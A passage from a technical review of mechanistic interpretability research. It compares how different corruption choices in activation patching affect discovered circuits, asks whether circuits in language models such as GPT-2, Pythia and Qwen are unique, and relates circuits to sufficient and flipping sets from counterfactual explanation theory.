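For toxicity, using ordinary web pages produced a circuit that shared almost no edges with the original, but the vectors were fairly similar and the steering still worked. Saadatinia and colleagues attribute this to the averaging. If two different sets of features point in roughly the same directions, their averages do too.

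For sycophancy, using Wikipedia articles and web pages as the contrast produced vectors that had no effect. The target prompts were multiple-choice questions, so they differed from these texts mostly in format. A circuit found with this contrast probably has more to do with the format than with flattery. This is another case of contrast dependence, though an unintended one.

Format can't be the whole problem, though, because most of the effect also disappeared on the new sample of matched prompts. It fell to 0.014, and Saadatinia and colleagues elsewhere treat anything below 0.02 as noise. On another random split of the data, the effect stayed at 0.073. The sycophancy circuit therefore seems fragile even when the contrast has the right form.

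### Zeros and resampling disagree about the same neurons

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) starts from a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire. Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, correctly answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", the villain. When Goodfire removed a group of 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba", the hero. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers made little difference. Yavuz asks how many neurons such an effect requires and whether other neurons could produce it. The experiments use smaller models and groups of 12 neurons, few enough for Yavuz to test all 4,096 subsets of each group.

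In the first experiment, Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities, each with two options. The score is the *margin*, the logit of the right option minus the logit of the wrong one. Yavuz selected 12 neurons for their effect when set to zero. Zeroing all 12 together lowered the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The sum of the selected neurons' separate effects almost exactly matched their combined effect. On ten new questions, zeroing the same neurons lowered the margin by 24%.

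When Yavuz replaced the same neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions, the margin changed by about 1% at most. This seems to weaken the earlier evidence that the group helps the model recall capitals.

The activations explain the difference. Their typical size was 2.53, but they typically differed from their average on the other questions by only 0.12, so zeroing a neuron changes its activation about 21 times as much as resampling it does. If the effect is proportional to the change, as in the invented model, resampling should lower the margin by only about 1%. These neurons resemble P, the signal that a name should come next. The model relies on them, but their activations are nearly the same for every question, so they can't do much to identify Paris as the answer.

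Both results are correct, but they answer different questions. Yavuz selected the group using only zeroing, and a search based on resampling would have given no reason to choose it. The comparison with random neurons didn't reveal this, so Yavuz recommends that researchers also try values from other inputs.

### Disjoint groups that change the same answer

Yavuz's second experiment uses questions that take two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to get from the film to Simba, then to Scar. Yavuz took activations from the simpler question of who the main character is and patched them into the longer one. The margin is now the logit for "Scar" minus the logit for "Simba", and the answer *flips* if the margin becomes negative.

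Yavuz wrote 20 such questions and tested each of three models, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, on the ten or eleven it could answer confidently enough. Patching 12 selected neurons flipped the answer in 28 of 32 cases, while patching 12 random neurons never flipped it.

For comparison, Yavuz also selected a group of neurons for each question by zeroing. This time, zeroing and resampling had similar effects. In Qwen3-1.7B, zeroing the group typically lowered the margin by 131%, and inserting values from an unrelated question lowered it by 137%. So the two corruptions can have similar effects if the neurons' activations differ from question to question.

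Patching and zeroing did affect the answer differently. Patching typically raised the logit for the intermediate name (such as "Simba") by 4.1 and lowered the logit for the right answer ("Scar") by 3.7, while zeroing mostly pushed the model away from the right answer. When asked which language people speak in the country whose capital is Madrid, Qwen3-1.7B answered "Spain" after patching but still answered "Spanish" after zeroing. Some of the effect of patching was just disruption, though, because patching the same neurons from an unrelated two-step question lowered the margin by 85% to 92%.

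The full group was rarely necessary. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that flipped the answer had four neurons in Qwen, seven in Gemma and eight in Llama. Yavuz then looked for pairs of subsets that shared no neurons but each flipped the answer. Among the questions whose answers the full group could flip, such pairs existed for three of ten in Qwen, seven of ten in Llama and seven of eight in Gemma. These pairs are examples of multiplicity, because both subsets flipped the answer for the same model, question and replacement values.

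Disjoint pairs were more common when the model was less sure of its answer. They existed in 13 of 15 cases with a margin below 4 and in 4 of 13 cases with a larger one. Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after looking at some of the data, so the exact numbers don't mean much, but simple arithmetic predicts the pattern. Suppose six neurons each lower the margin by 1. If the margin is 2.5, any three of them flip the answer, so the six can be split into two groups that each flip it. If the margin is 3.5, it takes four, and any two groups of four must share at least two neurons.

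The effects of Yavuz's neurons roughly added up, so two disjoint subsets may be two parts of one sum, each large enough to cross the threshold, rather than two mechanisms. Being able to change an answer also doesn't make a group of neurons a circuit that can produce one, and Yavuz doesn't claim to have found complete circuits. Yavuz identified the disjoint pairs from their margins and didn't check what text the model would generate.

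The groups were specific to particular questions. When Yavuz rephrased a question, the subsets' order of effectiveness barely changed. On other two-step questions, the full group typically lowered the margin by 9% to 18%, compared with 152% to 189% on its own question.

### Retesting circuits with mean ablation

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares zeros with means on a larger scale, across six tasks and five models of up to four billion parameters. It searches for a circuit on each of 1,000 prompts per task and keeps the components that appear in at least half of these circuits. It then measures whether a task's circuit is *consistent*, meaning that the same components recur from prompt to prompt, and *specific*, meaning that removing it damages that task more than removing another task's circuit does.

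Circuits made of attention heads and MLPs were consistent but not specific. With EAP-IG, a fast method that estimates patching effects from gradients, the shared components made up a median of 88.6% of each prompt's circuit. But removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more than removing another task's circuit. Circuits made of single neurons showed the opposite pattern. The shared neurons made up a median of 3.9% of each prompt's circuit, and removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by 29.4 points more than removing another task's.

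For mean ablation, the study averaged activations over corrupted prompts. *Necessity* is the extra accuracy lost from removing the circuit instead of a random set of the same size, as a share of the model's normal accuracy.

| EAP-IG circuits | Necessity, zeros | Necessity, means | Specificity gap, zeros | Specificity gap, means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLPs | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
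| Neurons | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 points | 36.1 points |

The accuracy losses under the two ablations correlated at 0.97 for heads and MLPs and 0.86 for neurons. Yavuz's capital neurons behaved differently, probably because of how each study found its components. EAP-IG multiplies a gradient by the difference between a component's activations on the clean and corrupted prompts, so it gives a low score to a component whose activation hardly changes between them. Yavuz's search by zeroing could still select such a component.

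The rerun supports the study's conclusions about necessity and specificity, but it provides little evidence about whether the circuits depend on the corruption, because it tests the same circuits in two ways without searching for them again using different corrupted prompts.

The study also provides a baseline for overlap. With the same clean and corrupted prompts, EAP-IG and another attribution method, RelP, found circuits of heads and MLPs with a Jaccard index of only 0.23. The EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average index of 0.56, mostly because they contained the same MLPs. An overlap of 0.5 between two corruptions could therefore mean that the circuits share a mechanism, or only that both contain MLPs the model uses across tasks. A low overlap isn't necessarily due to the corruption either, since changing the attribution method can also lower it.

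### Gaussian noise and swapped names

The first systematic comparison of corruptions, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), covers two ways to corrupt a prompt. *Gaussian noise* adds large random numbers to the model's internal representation of the important words. *Token replacement* swaps those words for similar ones, such as "the Eiffel Tower" for "the Colosseum".

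An influential earlier study used noise to argue that language models recall facts mainly in their early and middle MLPs. *Towards Best Practices* repeats the experiment in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, with 145 pairs of prompts. With noise, the effect of restoring MLPs peaked clearly around layer 16, but with token replacement this peak almost disappeared. Across different settings, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with token replacement. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, however, token replacement gave the sharper result.

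For the indirect-object task, the researchers corrupted the second "John" with either noise or token replacement. When they measured the effect on the probability of the right name, each method found six of 13 known heads from the circuit, but not the same six. Only noise found a head that detects repeated names, and only token replacement found one that copies the right name to the output.

Contrast dependence may explain the first difference. Token replacement turned the second "John" into "Mary", so the corrupted prompt still contained a repeated name, whereas noise removed the repetition. A head that signals repetition would therefore have behaved similarly on the original and token-replaced prompts, but differently on the noised one.

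But noise also made one of the heads that detect repetition appear to *harm* the model's performance, which looks wrong because earlier work had shown that this head helps. The head reads the noisy representation directly, and its usual attention pattern largely disappeared. *Towards Best Practices* suggests that noise breaks the model's usual mechanisms, which would make this result a side effect of the corruption rather than the answer to a different question.

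### Reading overlap together with transfer

Two circuits with low overlap may do different jobs, or they may be alternative ways of doing the same job. In the invented model, the circuits D and M do different jobs. They have nothing in common, and each scores 0 on the other's faithfulness test. Suppose instead that two heads, D₁ and D₂, both detect the repeated name and that either is enough. A search that replaces the second "John" with "Alice" might keep D₁, and one that uses "Susan" might keep D₂. These circuits also have nothing in common, but each scores 1 on the other's test, so they are two valid answers to the same question.

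In real models, structurally different circuits sometimes work about equally well on the same prompts and sometimes don't, at least when researchers vary the prompts instead of the corruption. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares circuits for variants of the same task. In one case, two variants had circuits with an overlap of 0.46. On the second variant, its own circuit kept 93% of the model's performance, while the first variant's circuit kept only 39%. By contrast, Makou and colleagues found structurally different circuits for common and rare words that worked about equally well on both.

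| Study | What varied | Structural overlap | Transfer | Authors' reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pomerants and colleagues | four corruptions of a repeat | smallest circuits largely inside the others | good | shared mechanism, more or less compact circuits |
| Saadatinia and colleagues, toxicity | contrast text | 0.07 to 0.82 | no circuit test, but steering still worked | vectors are more stable than edges |
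| Saadatinia and colleagues, sycophancy | contrast text | 0.00 to 0.20 | no circuit test, and steering failed with unmatched text | the contrast needs the same format |
| Yavuz, capitals | zeros or resampling | same neurons throughout | large effect with zeros, almost none with resampling | no evidence of content specific to a question |
| *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* | zeros or means | same circuits throughout | losses of accuracy closely correlated | conclusions hold under both |
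| *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* | noise or token replacement | partly different heads | not tested | noise may break the model's mechanisms |
| *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* | variants of a task | 0.46 in the case above | failed | the variants' circuits are not interchangeable |
| Makou and colleagues | word frequency | structurally distinct | good | same computation |

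Of the studies that vary the corruption, only the one on ESM-3 both repeated the search under each corruption and tested each circuit under the others, so only it can distinguish the two situations. A circuit may do badly under a corruption simply because that corruption is harsh, so Pomerants and colleagues divided each score by the score of the circuit found under the corruption used for the test.

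A transfer test can also be so lenient that circuits pass even when they differ. Makou and colleagues checked for this by training small transformers on a task with two rules. One cue means the model should copy a word from the prompt, and another means it should ignore the prompt and answer from memory. Direct ablations in six of these models confirmed that the models used different groups of components for the two rules. The researchers then ran their usual search and comparison, which correctly found that the circuits differed in both structure and function. This makes the good transfer they found between common and rare words more convincing. The ESM-3 comparison used a lenient test and had no such check.

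Pomerants and colleagues also designed all four corruptions to show how the model behaves without a repeat, so one would hope for good transfer between them. Transfer would be more surprising between corruptions that remove different information, like the Italian translation and the change of landmark in the Colosseum example, but none of these studies tested that.

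## Is the circuit unique once the corruption is fixed?

Suppose a model's output depends on three components:

$$\text{output} = (A \text{ or } B) \text{ and } C$$

All three are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. To test a circuit, we keep its components at 1 and set the rest to 0:

| Components kept | Output |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 1 |
| A and C | 1 |
| B and C | 1 |
| A and B | 0 |
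| any one alone | 0 |

Two minimal circuits pass the test, {A, C} and {B, C}. Each scores F = 1 and stops working if it loses a component. The model, prompts, corruption and test are the same for both, so this is multiplicity, not contrast dependence, and more data wouldn't help anyone choose between them.

Researchers often also check that the behaviour disappears when they remove the circuit from the full model. Both circuits pass this check only because both contain C. If another component, D, could replace C, then {A, C} and {B, D} would have nothing in common, and the model would still work after we removed either circuit. So two circuits that both pass the removal check normally share an important component. They may not if some of the remaining components push towards the wrong answer.

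### Every explanation of a toy network

In a small enough network, one can list every explanation and check how many are valid. Méloux and colleagues did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) with small MLPs they trained on Boolean (true-or-false) functions like the gate above. According to Makou and colleagues, the work covers two ways of explaining a network: finding a circuit and then working out which algorithm it implements, or proposing an algorithm and then looking for it in the network.

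Neither way gave a unique answer. Méloux and colleagues found several circuits that made no errors, and several interpretations of each circuit. They could also match the steps of several algorithms to parts of the same network, and intervening on those parts had the predicted effects. The number of valid explanations grew dramatically with the size of the network.

One circuit can have several interpretations, so we may settle on a circuit and still not know what it computes. In the gate, for example, if A and C are always both 1 or both 0 in our prompts, the circuit {A, C} behaves the same whether it computes "A and C" or "A or C".

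### Noise in the search

Two searches can also return different circuits because of chance. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) treats a discovered circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts. It studies EAP-IG, which averages each edge's score over the sample and keeps the edges with the largest averages. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) reports that a new sample from the same distribution gives a significantly different circuit.

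Suppose three edges have true average scores of 0.90, 0.51 and 0.49, and the method keeps two. The last two may easily swap ranks in a new sample of prompts, which would change the circuit. With enough prompts their order would become stable, whereas {A, C} and {B, C} would remain tied.

Some of this noise comes from the way EAP-IG calculates its scores. It moves the input from corrupted to clean in K small steps and records the gradient g at each step, which measures how strongly the output responds to an activation a. It then multiplies the average gradient by the total change in the activation. Wu and colleagues instead multiply each gradient by the change in that step:

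$$I_{\text{EAP-IG}}=(a_K-a_0)\,\frac1K\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k \qquad\qquad I_{\text{new}}=\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a_{k+1}-a_k)$$

Suppose the activation rises by 1 in the first of two steps, when the gradient is 2, and doesn't change in the second, when the gradient is 0. The output rises by 2, which is the new score, but EAP-IG multiplies the total change in activation (1) by the average gradient (1) and gives 1. Wu and colleagues prove that when the outputs of several branches add up, the new score always ranks a branch higher if patching it changes the output more, which EAP-IG's score doesn't always do.

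They then drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a set of about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits. The new method's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more, and were similarly faithful. Better scoring therefore removes some of the disagreement between circuits, and only the remaining disagreement could be due to there being more than one valid circuit.

### Searching for a circuit that doesn't overlap

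To find out how different two valid circuits can be, one can search for a second circuit that avoids the first. This is the approach of Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. They build on a method called DiscoGP, which gives each edge e an adjustable number l_e. The function σ turns this number into a value between 0 and 1 that expresses how likely the edge is to stay in the circuit. DiscoGP adjusts the numbers until the circuit gives the right answers, uses few edges, and leaves the rest of the model unable to do the task. After finding a first circuit R, Chen and colleagues add a penalty for using its edges again:

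$$\text{loss}_{\text{new}}=\text{loss}_{\text{DiscoGP}}+\lambda\,\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e\in R}\sigma(l_e)$$

The search minimises the loss, |E| is the number of edges in the model, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

Everything outside the circuit gets zeros. Chen and colleagues call a circuit that still works under this condition a *sheaf*. A prompt counts as correct if the right name is more likely than the wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. On the indirect-object task, the search found these two circuits in GPT-2 small:

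| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Share of the model's edges | 3.56% | 3.97% |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without the circuit | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The two circuits share 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. On eight other benchmark tasks, mostly about grammar, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5.1% to 11.0%, and every circuit was at least 91% accurate. Without the penalty, two runs from different random starting points overlapped by 18.5% to 26.4%. Repeating an ordinary search a few times would therefore make the circuit look more stable than it is.

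Chen and colleagues describe the 4.1% as close to what chance would produce. The model has about 32,500 edges, so two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46 edges. The real circuits share twice as many, but this is still very few.

The two circuits mostly use the same components. Each contains around 70% of the attention heads, MLPs and other nodes, and their node overlap is 64.2%. They differ mainly in which connections between these components they keep.

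Other search methods also return different circuits after changes that shouldn't matter. ACDC, for example, must examine the heads within a layer in some order. When Chen and colleagues varied this order but kept the threshold and the corrupted prompts the same, the circuits had only 174 of 608 edges in common. The circuits averaged 353 edges and about 91% accuracy.

How many circuits are valid also depends on how strictly one defines the behaviour. Edge Pruning, another method that adjusts a number for each edge, usually looks for a circuit that reproduces the full model's probabilities for every possible next word. With this requirement, the least similar pair of circuits for the indirect-object task had an overlap of 0.34. When the circuit only had to get the names right, the lowest overlap fell to 0.06. A looser requirement lets more circuits pass, just as a lower approval threshold lets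 more changes count as valid counterfactuals.

According to Chen and colleagues, these circuits are all active while the model runs normally, unlike backup heads, which do little until something else fails. Their tests don't fully establish this. A circuit that works with 96% of the model's connections set to zero must be able to produce the answer, but the intact model may rely mainly on one of the circuits or on a mixture of them.

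### What twenty circuits have in common

Chen and colleagues repeated the search until they had 20 circuits for the indirect-object task, with an average accuracy of 99.6%. Together the circuits used 7,382 edges, but only 11 appeared in all 20 circuits. Chen and colleagues conclude that the searches don't converge on a common core.

This conclusion is too strong. Each circuit contains about 3% of the model's edges, so if the circuits were unrelated, we would expect no edge to appear in all 20. When Chen and colleagues ran the 11 shared edges alone, accuracy was still above 90%, so these few edges appear to account for much of the circuits' accuracy. The removal check makes this less surprising, since it favours circuits that share something essential, like C in the gate.

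An exhaustive search within the 11 edges then found three that together reach 86.7% without the others. They form a chain from the input, through the first layer's MLP and one attention head in layer 10, to the output. The chain supplies only the information the head copies, not the information it would normally use to decide where to attend, so the head should attend equally to every earlier word. Earlier research on GPT-2 found that this head lowers the logits of words it attends to. If it does so here, it lowers the logit of the repeated name more than that of the name that occurs once, which leaves the correct name with the higher logit. That would be a shortcut that happens to solve the task, quite unlike the circuit Wang and colleagues described.

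Chen and colleagues argue that even these three edges aren't essential. Removing any one of them from the full model leaves accuracy at 99.8% or more, but removing any two lowers it to about 31%, which is worse than guessing. When they excluded all three from DiscoGP's search, it found no circuit with accuracy above 80%.

When the prompts were split by the order of the names, DiscoGP found sparse circuits for each order that worked well without the three banned edges. The right answer is the first name in one order, as in "Jason and Dustin found a necklace. Dustin gave it to", and the second name in the other. But if the right answer is always the first name, a circuit can succeed by picking that name, without detecting that the other one is repeated. So this result doesn't show that a circuit for the mixed task could work with all three edges removed.

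### Why different sums can match

Chen and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why circuits with little overlap exist. It assumes the following:

- Edges add their contributions to the residual stream, and removing an edge takes its contribution away. The proof ignores the normalisation steps in a real transformer.
- On the task's prompts, the effects of the edges on the logits also add up, apart from a small error.
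- On every prompt, the full model's preferred answer leads by at least γ, and removing edges changes no logit by as much as γ/2.
- Two sets of edges exist that overlap very little and whose total contributions nearly match.

The preferred answer's logit falls by less than γ/2 and any other answer's rises by less than γ/2, so the preferred answer still has the highest logit. Both circuits therefore give the same answers as the full model.

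The last assumption contains most of what we would want the theorem to prove. Chen and colleagues support it with a counting argument. As an invented example, suppose a model has 20 edges, each edge contributes between −1 and 1 to a single logit on a single prompt, and a circuit consists of five edges.

1. There are 15,504 ways to choose five edges out of 20.
2. Each circuit's total lies between −5 and 5. If we round it to the nearest 0.1, there are at most 101 possible results.
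3. There are many more circuits than results, so some result must belong to at least 154 circuits. Their totals differ by at most 0.1.
4. Only 76 of the possible circuits share four or five edges with any given circuit, counting the circuit itself. So at least two of the 154 share no more than three edges.

This is a *subset-sum* argument: different subsets of numbers can have nearly the same sum. It weakens as the circuits have to match on more prompts. Two prompts give 101² = 10,201 possible results, and three give over a million, far more than the number of circuits. The simplified graph in the proof has 156 edges for GPT-2 small, which allows about 10⁴⁷ circuits. At the same level of rounding, 24 logits would give more results than circuits. The graph in the experiments has far more edges, so the argument holds for more prompts there, but each additional prompt still multiplies the number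 of possible results.

The counting also shows only that two circuits match each other. Both could total −3 and give the wrong answer, so it is a separate assumption that they stay close to the full model. The theorem also doesn't cover the gate at the start of this section, where the contributions aren't additive and there are multiple circuits because A and B are interchangeable. The theorem is best understood as describing one way such circuits can arise. The evidence that they do arise in GPT-2 comes from the searches.

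### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

Two different circuits may still do the same thing. Makou and colleagues studied this with a copying task. The model reads five words and a target word, then ten unrelated words, then the first five again, and has to produce the target. The corrupted prompt replaces the repeated five words with random ones. All the words in a prompt come from one frequency band, and the bands range from rare to very common.

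They ran ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. For each model they used four frequency bands and a mixed control, with three fresh samples of words per condition, which gave 75 circuits.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy on own band | Accuracy on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
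| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

Circuits from the same band are the most relevant to uniqueness, because only the sample of words varies between them. In the largest model, just 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three circuits for a band. Yet a circuit worked about equally well on its own sample and on another from the same band, with accuracy ratios between 0.990 and 1.017.

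Changing the band reduced the overlap only slightly more than drawing a new sample did. Circuits also transferred well between bands on average, though not equally well in both directions. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words were 92% accurate on more common words, but circuits for more common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, because the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the edges in the smaller ones. That seems plausible, since in a second task, where a verb has to agree with its subject, the circuits for rarer words weren't consistently larger and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

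The edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model above 70M. The edges that appeared in all five recovered much less, from 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model down to 14% in the largest. The gate behaves the same way, because the only component that {A, C} and {B, C} share is C, which does nothing alone.

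### Do the circuits compute the same thing?

Makou and colleagues also tested the models without using the circuits. They took the residual stream at the last word of a prompt from one band, inserted it into a run on a prompt from another band, and checked whether the model gave the first prompt's answer. The models above 70M did so at least 94% of the time, and the rate was almost the same when both prompts came from the same band.

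This evidence is weaker than it looks because the swap worked best near the end of the network, and in two of these four models in the last layer, where the answer is probably already complete. The result therefore shows that the models represent the answer in the same way for rare and common words, but it gives less evidence about how they compute it.

The positive control described earlier is more persuasive. In the small transformers with separate rules for copying and for answering from memory, circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly, while circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.21. The edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. But this was a large difference in a small model, and a subtler difference might go unnoticed.

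The lenient test mentioned earlier keeps every connection leaving a chosen component. It would have hidden much of the variation between circuits, because it adds back connections that the search had rejected, which makes circuits that use the same components through different connections look alike. In the largest model, the connections common to all five conditions scored about 12% when Makou and colleagues kept only those connections, but about 97% under the lenient test.

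Makou and colleagues distinguish three possible sources of the variation:

- the search is unstable
- several subgraphs are equally valid
- the model really contains several independent pathways

They say their evidence directly supports only the first two. The gate contains two real pathways, because A and B are each sufficient on their own. In Pythia, several valid subgraphs might instead be different selections from one distributed computation. Showing that the pathways are independent would require disabling several circuits in a targeted way and seeing what still works.

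### Do different templates trigger different circuits?

Wu and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They took 1,000 prompts for the same task, written in different templates, and found a circuit for each one separately. In GPT-2 small, the templates for subject-verb agreement formed two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. Circuits also separated by template on the indirect-object and number-comparison tasks, and the same happened in Pythia-160M.

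Wu and colleagues conclude that the model uses different circuits for different templates. Because a task can be written in countless templates, they doubt that anyone could find a complete circuit for it. They also tested models with mostly zero weights, hoping that these would have to use the same circuit for every template. Overlap between templates did increase as the weights became sparser. But for one task, overlap with other tasks rose by about as much, so the models may just have been reusing the same neurons for several purposes.

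The findings themselves don't conflict, because the two studies varied different things. Makou and colleagues changed how common the words were within a fixed template, while Wu and colleagues changed the template, which also changes the clean and corrupted prompts. A model might well process rare and common words in the same way but process sentences with different structures in different ways.

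The studies do disagree about what can be inferred from a circuit's structure. Makou and colleagues hold that different edges aren't enough to show different mechanisms, and that a transfer test has to confirm the difference. Wu and colleagues rely mainly on the lack of overlap. They describe one case where a circuit that should have encouraged plural verbs encouraged singular ones on another prompt, but they don't test transfer between templates systematically.

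Two clearly separated groups are harder to explain as noise than the small differences between Makou's frequency bands, but the groups could still come from interchangeable components. If one template makes A score slightly higher than B and another makes B score slightly higher than A, a search will always return {A, C} for the first template and {B, C} for the second, even though either circuit would work for both.

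Other evidence suggests that some variants of a task need their own circuits. In the earlier example from *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, one variant's circuit kept only 39% of the model's performance on the other. One could check whether this is true of Wu's templates by taking a circuit from each group, keeping only its selected edges, and testing it on the other group's prompts. If both circuits worked there, the templates would be selecting between equally valid circuits. If both failed, the difference would reflect contrast dependence.

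### Testing every subset of 14 heads

Testing every possible circuit avoids search noise. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, came close to this for the indirect-object task. They chose the 14 most influential attention heads in GPT-2 small and tested all 16,384 subsets of them on 2,048 prompt pairs. They did the same in five models with GPT-2 small's architecture that differed from one another only in random seed.

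Their test replaces the chosen heads' activations with those from a *donor* prompt and counts how often the model gives the donor's answer. GPT-2 small needed three heads to pass, while each of the five other models needed two. At a stricter threshold of 95%, some of those five needed two heads and others three. All six models were at least 98.9% accurate on the task, so the difference was not visible in their behaviour.

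These differences between networks are a form of model multiplicity, like Breiman's 32 solutions from 100 training runs. They don't show that any one network has several circuits. He and colleagues found that the circuit was close to unique within each of the five models. Among all 10,296 pairs of heads, exactly one passed.

This result is compatible with the many circuits that Chen and colleagues found, partly because the tests differ. Suppose an invented model has five heads that all write the right name, with strengths of 4, 4, 1, 1 and 1. If we keep one head and replace the others with zeros, even the weakest head produces the right name, so each of the five heads is a valid circuit by itself. In the donor test, the heads we leave alone still write the original name, and the donor's heads have to outweigh them. The total strength is 11, so the donor's heads need at least 6. The two strong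 heads have 8 together, and no other pair has more than 5, so exactly one pair passes.

Even when the smallest circuit is unique, larger circuits can also pass the test without containing any unnecessary heads. In the same invented model, one strong head and two weak ones have a total strength of 6 and pass the donor test. All three are needed, because removing any of them lowers the total to 5 or less. There are six such sets of three, so the model has seven circuits with no unnecessary heads, including the pair. He and colleagues measure circuit size by the smallest set that passes, and one working pair is enough to show that this size is at most two. Counting the larger circuits with no unnecessary heads would require further analysis of the 16,384 scores.

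## Is this the same problem as the multiplicity of counterfactual explanations?

In explainable AI, the explanation is a counterfactual found by a search, whereas in activation patching the researcher first chooses a counterfactual input and then searches for a circuit, which is the explanation.

In Mueller's example of subject-verb agreement, a language model should continue "The manager" with "is". The researcher picks "The managers" as the corrupted prompt because it is a very small change that makes "are" the right continuation. "The model would have written 'are' if the subject had been plural" could itself be a counterfactual explanation, but here the researcher uses the corrupted prompt only to find the components that distinguish singular from plural.

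| | Refused loan | Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed before the search | model, applicant, wanted decision | model, prompts, corruption, threshold |
| Result of the search | a changed input | a set of components |
| The result is valid if | the decision changes | the behaviour remains |

Changing the corruption is like changing the foil in a contrastive question. Having many counterfactual explanations for one loan decision is more like having many valid circuits for one task under the same corruption.

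Counterfactual explanation is most like circuit discovery in the version that Fernández-Loría and colleagues use, because both fix the replacement values in advance. An earlier form of their method, for classifying documents, removed a word by setting its feature to zero, which corresponds to zero ablation. Their own version also allows averages, which correspond to mean ablation. Both methods then search for a set, but the counterfactual method looks for features whose replacement changes the decision, while circuit discovery looks for components that preserve the behaviour when the researcher replaces everything else.

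### Sufficient sets and flipping sets

A *sufficient set* is a set of feature values that guarantees the prediction whatever values the other features take. A *flipping set* is a set of features whose values can be altered to change the prediction while the other features stay fixed. Either kind is minimal if no smaller set within it has the same property. In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved that the two kinds of set determine each other. They call the minimal ones abductive and contrastive explanations, respectively.

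A *hitting set* for a collection of sets contains at least one member of each set. The theorem is that the minimal flipping sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal sufficient sets, and vice versa.

We can check this on the gate (A or B) and C, whose minimal sufficient sets are {A, C} and {B, C}. C is in both, so {C} is a hitting set. Without C, we need A for the first and B for the second, which gives {A, B}. {C} and {A, B} are the two minimal ways to stop the gate. In the other direction, hitting both {C} and {A, B} takes C and one of A and B, so we get back the two circuits {A, C} and {B, C}.

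Changing a set of features can flip the output exactly when the set shares a feature with every sufficient set. If it shares none with some sufficient set, changing it leaves that sufficient set untouched, so the output can't change. If it shares a feature with every sufficient set, the features outside it don't contain a sufficient set, so the output can change.

The two lists contain the same information, but one can be much longer. If the output needs A, B and C together, there is one minimal sufficient set, {A, B, C}, and there are three minimal flipping sets, {A}, {B} and {C}. If any one of the three is enough, there are three minimal sufficient sets and one minimal flipping set. Chen and colleagues sorted circuit edges into AND and OR gates and derived a similar pattern. The smallest faithful circuit needs every edge into an AND gate but only one into each OR gate. The smallest complete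 circuit, which also has to capture the backups, needs every edge into an OR gate but only one into each AND gate.

The theorem also implies that there are several minimal sufficient sets exactly when some minimal flipping set has more than one member. If every minimal flipping set had just one member, a sufficient set would have to contain all of those members, so there would be only one minimal sufficient set, however many minimal flipping sets there were.

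The refused loan illustrates this. Suppose again that the invented bank gives men 6 extra points, and our applicant, a woman, is 6 points short. She would get the loan if she had enough extra income, enough extra savings or fewer debts, or if she were a man, so there are four minimal flipping sets of one feature each. These sets list features, not amounts, so £12,000 and £100,000 of extra income count as the same set. The only minimal sufficient set contains all four features, so this decision has just one sufficient reason even though it has many counterfactuals.

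If the bank only has to send one counterfactual, it can hide the role of the applicant's sex in its decision. It couldn't leave sex out of a sufficient reason for the refusal, because changing her sex would reverse the decision. But the sufficient reason would list everything the bank looks at, so she would learn little about what to do next.

A circuit that leaves out B likewise doesn't show that the model never uses B. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) adds that a feature is in some minimal sufficient set exactly when it is in some minimal flipping set, so a complete list of either kind would include B. Ignatiev and colleagues point out that the flipping sets with one member are exactly the features that occur in every sufficient set. In the gate, only C occurs in every sufficient set, so we would find only C by noising one component at a time.

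Ignatiev and colleagues listed the sufficient sets and flipping sets for every prediction that tree-based models made on six datasets. The average number per prediction ranged from about two of each to 59 sufficient sets and 67 flipping sets on a German credit dataset. Flipping sets were more numerous on all six datasets and tended to be smaller.

The theorem covers the question "why this prediction rather than any other?", but not questions with a specific foil. For example, a set of heads whose replacement stops the model from answering "Mary" fits the theorem, but a set whose replacement makes the model specifically answer "John" need not.

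### When does the link hold for circuits?

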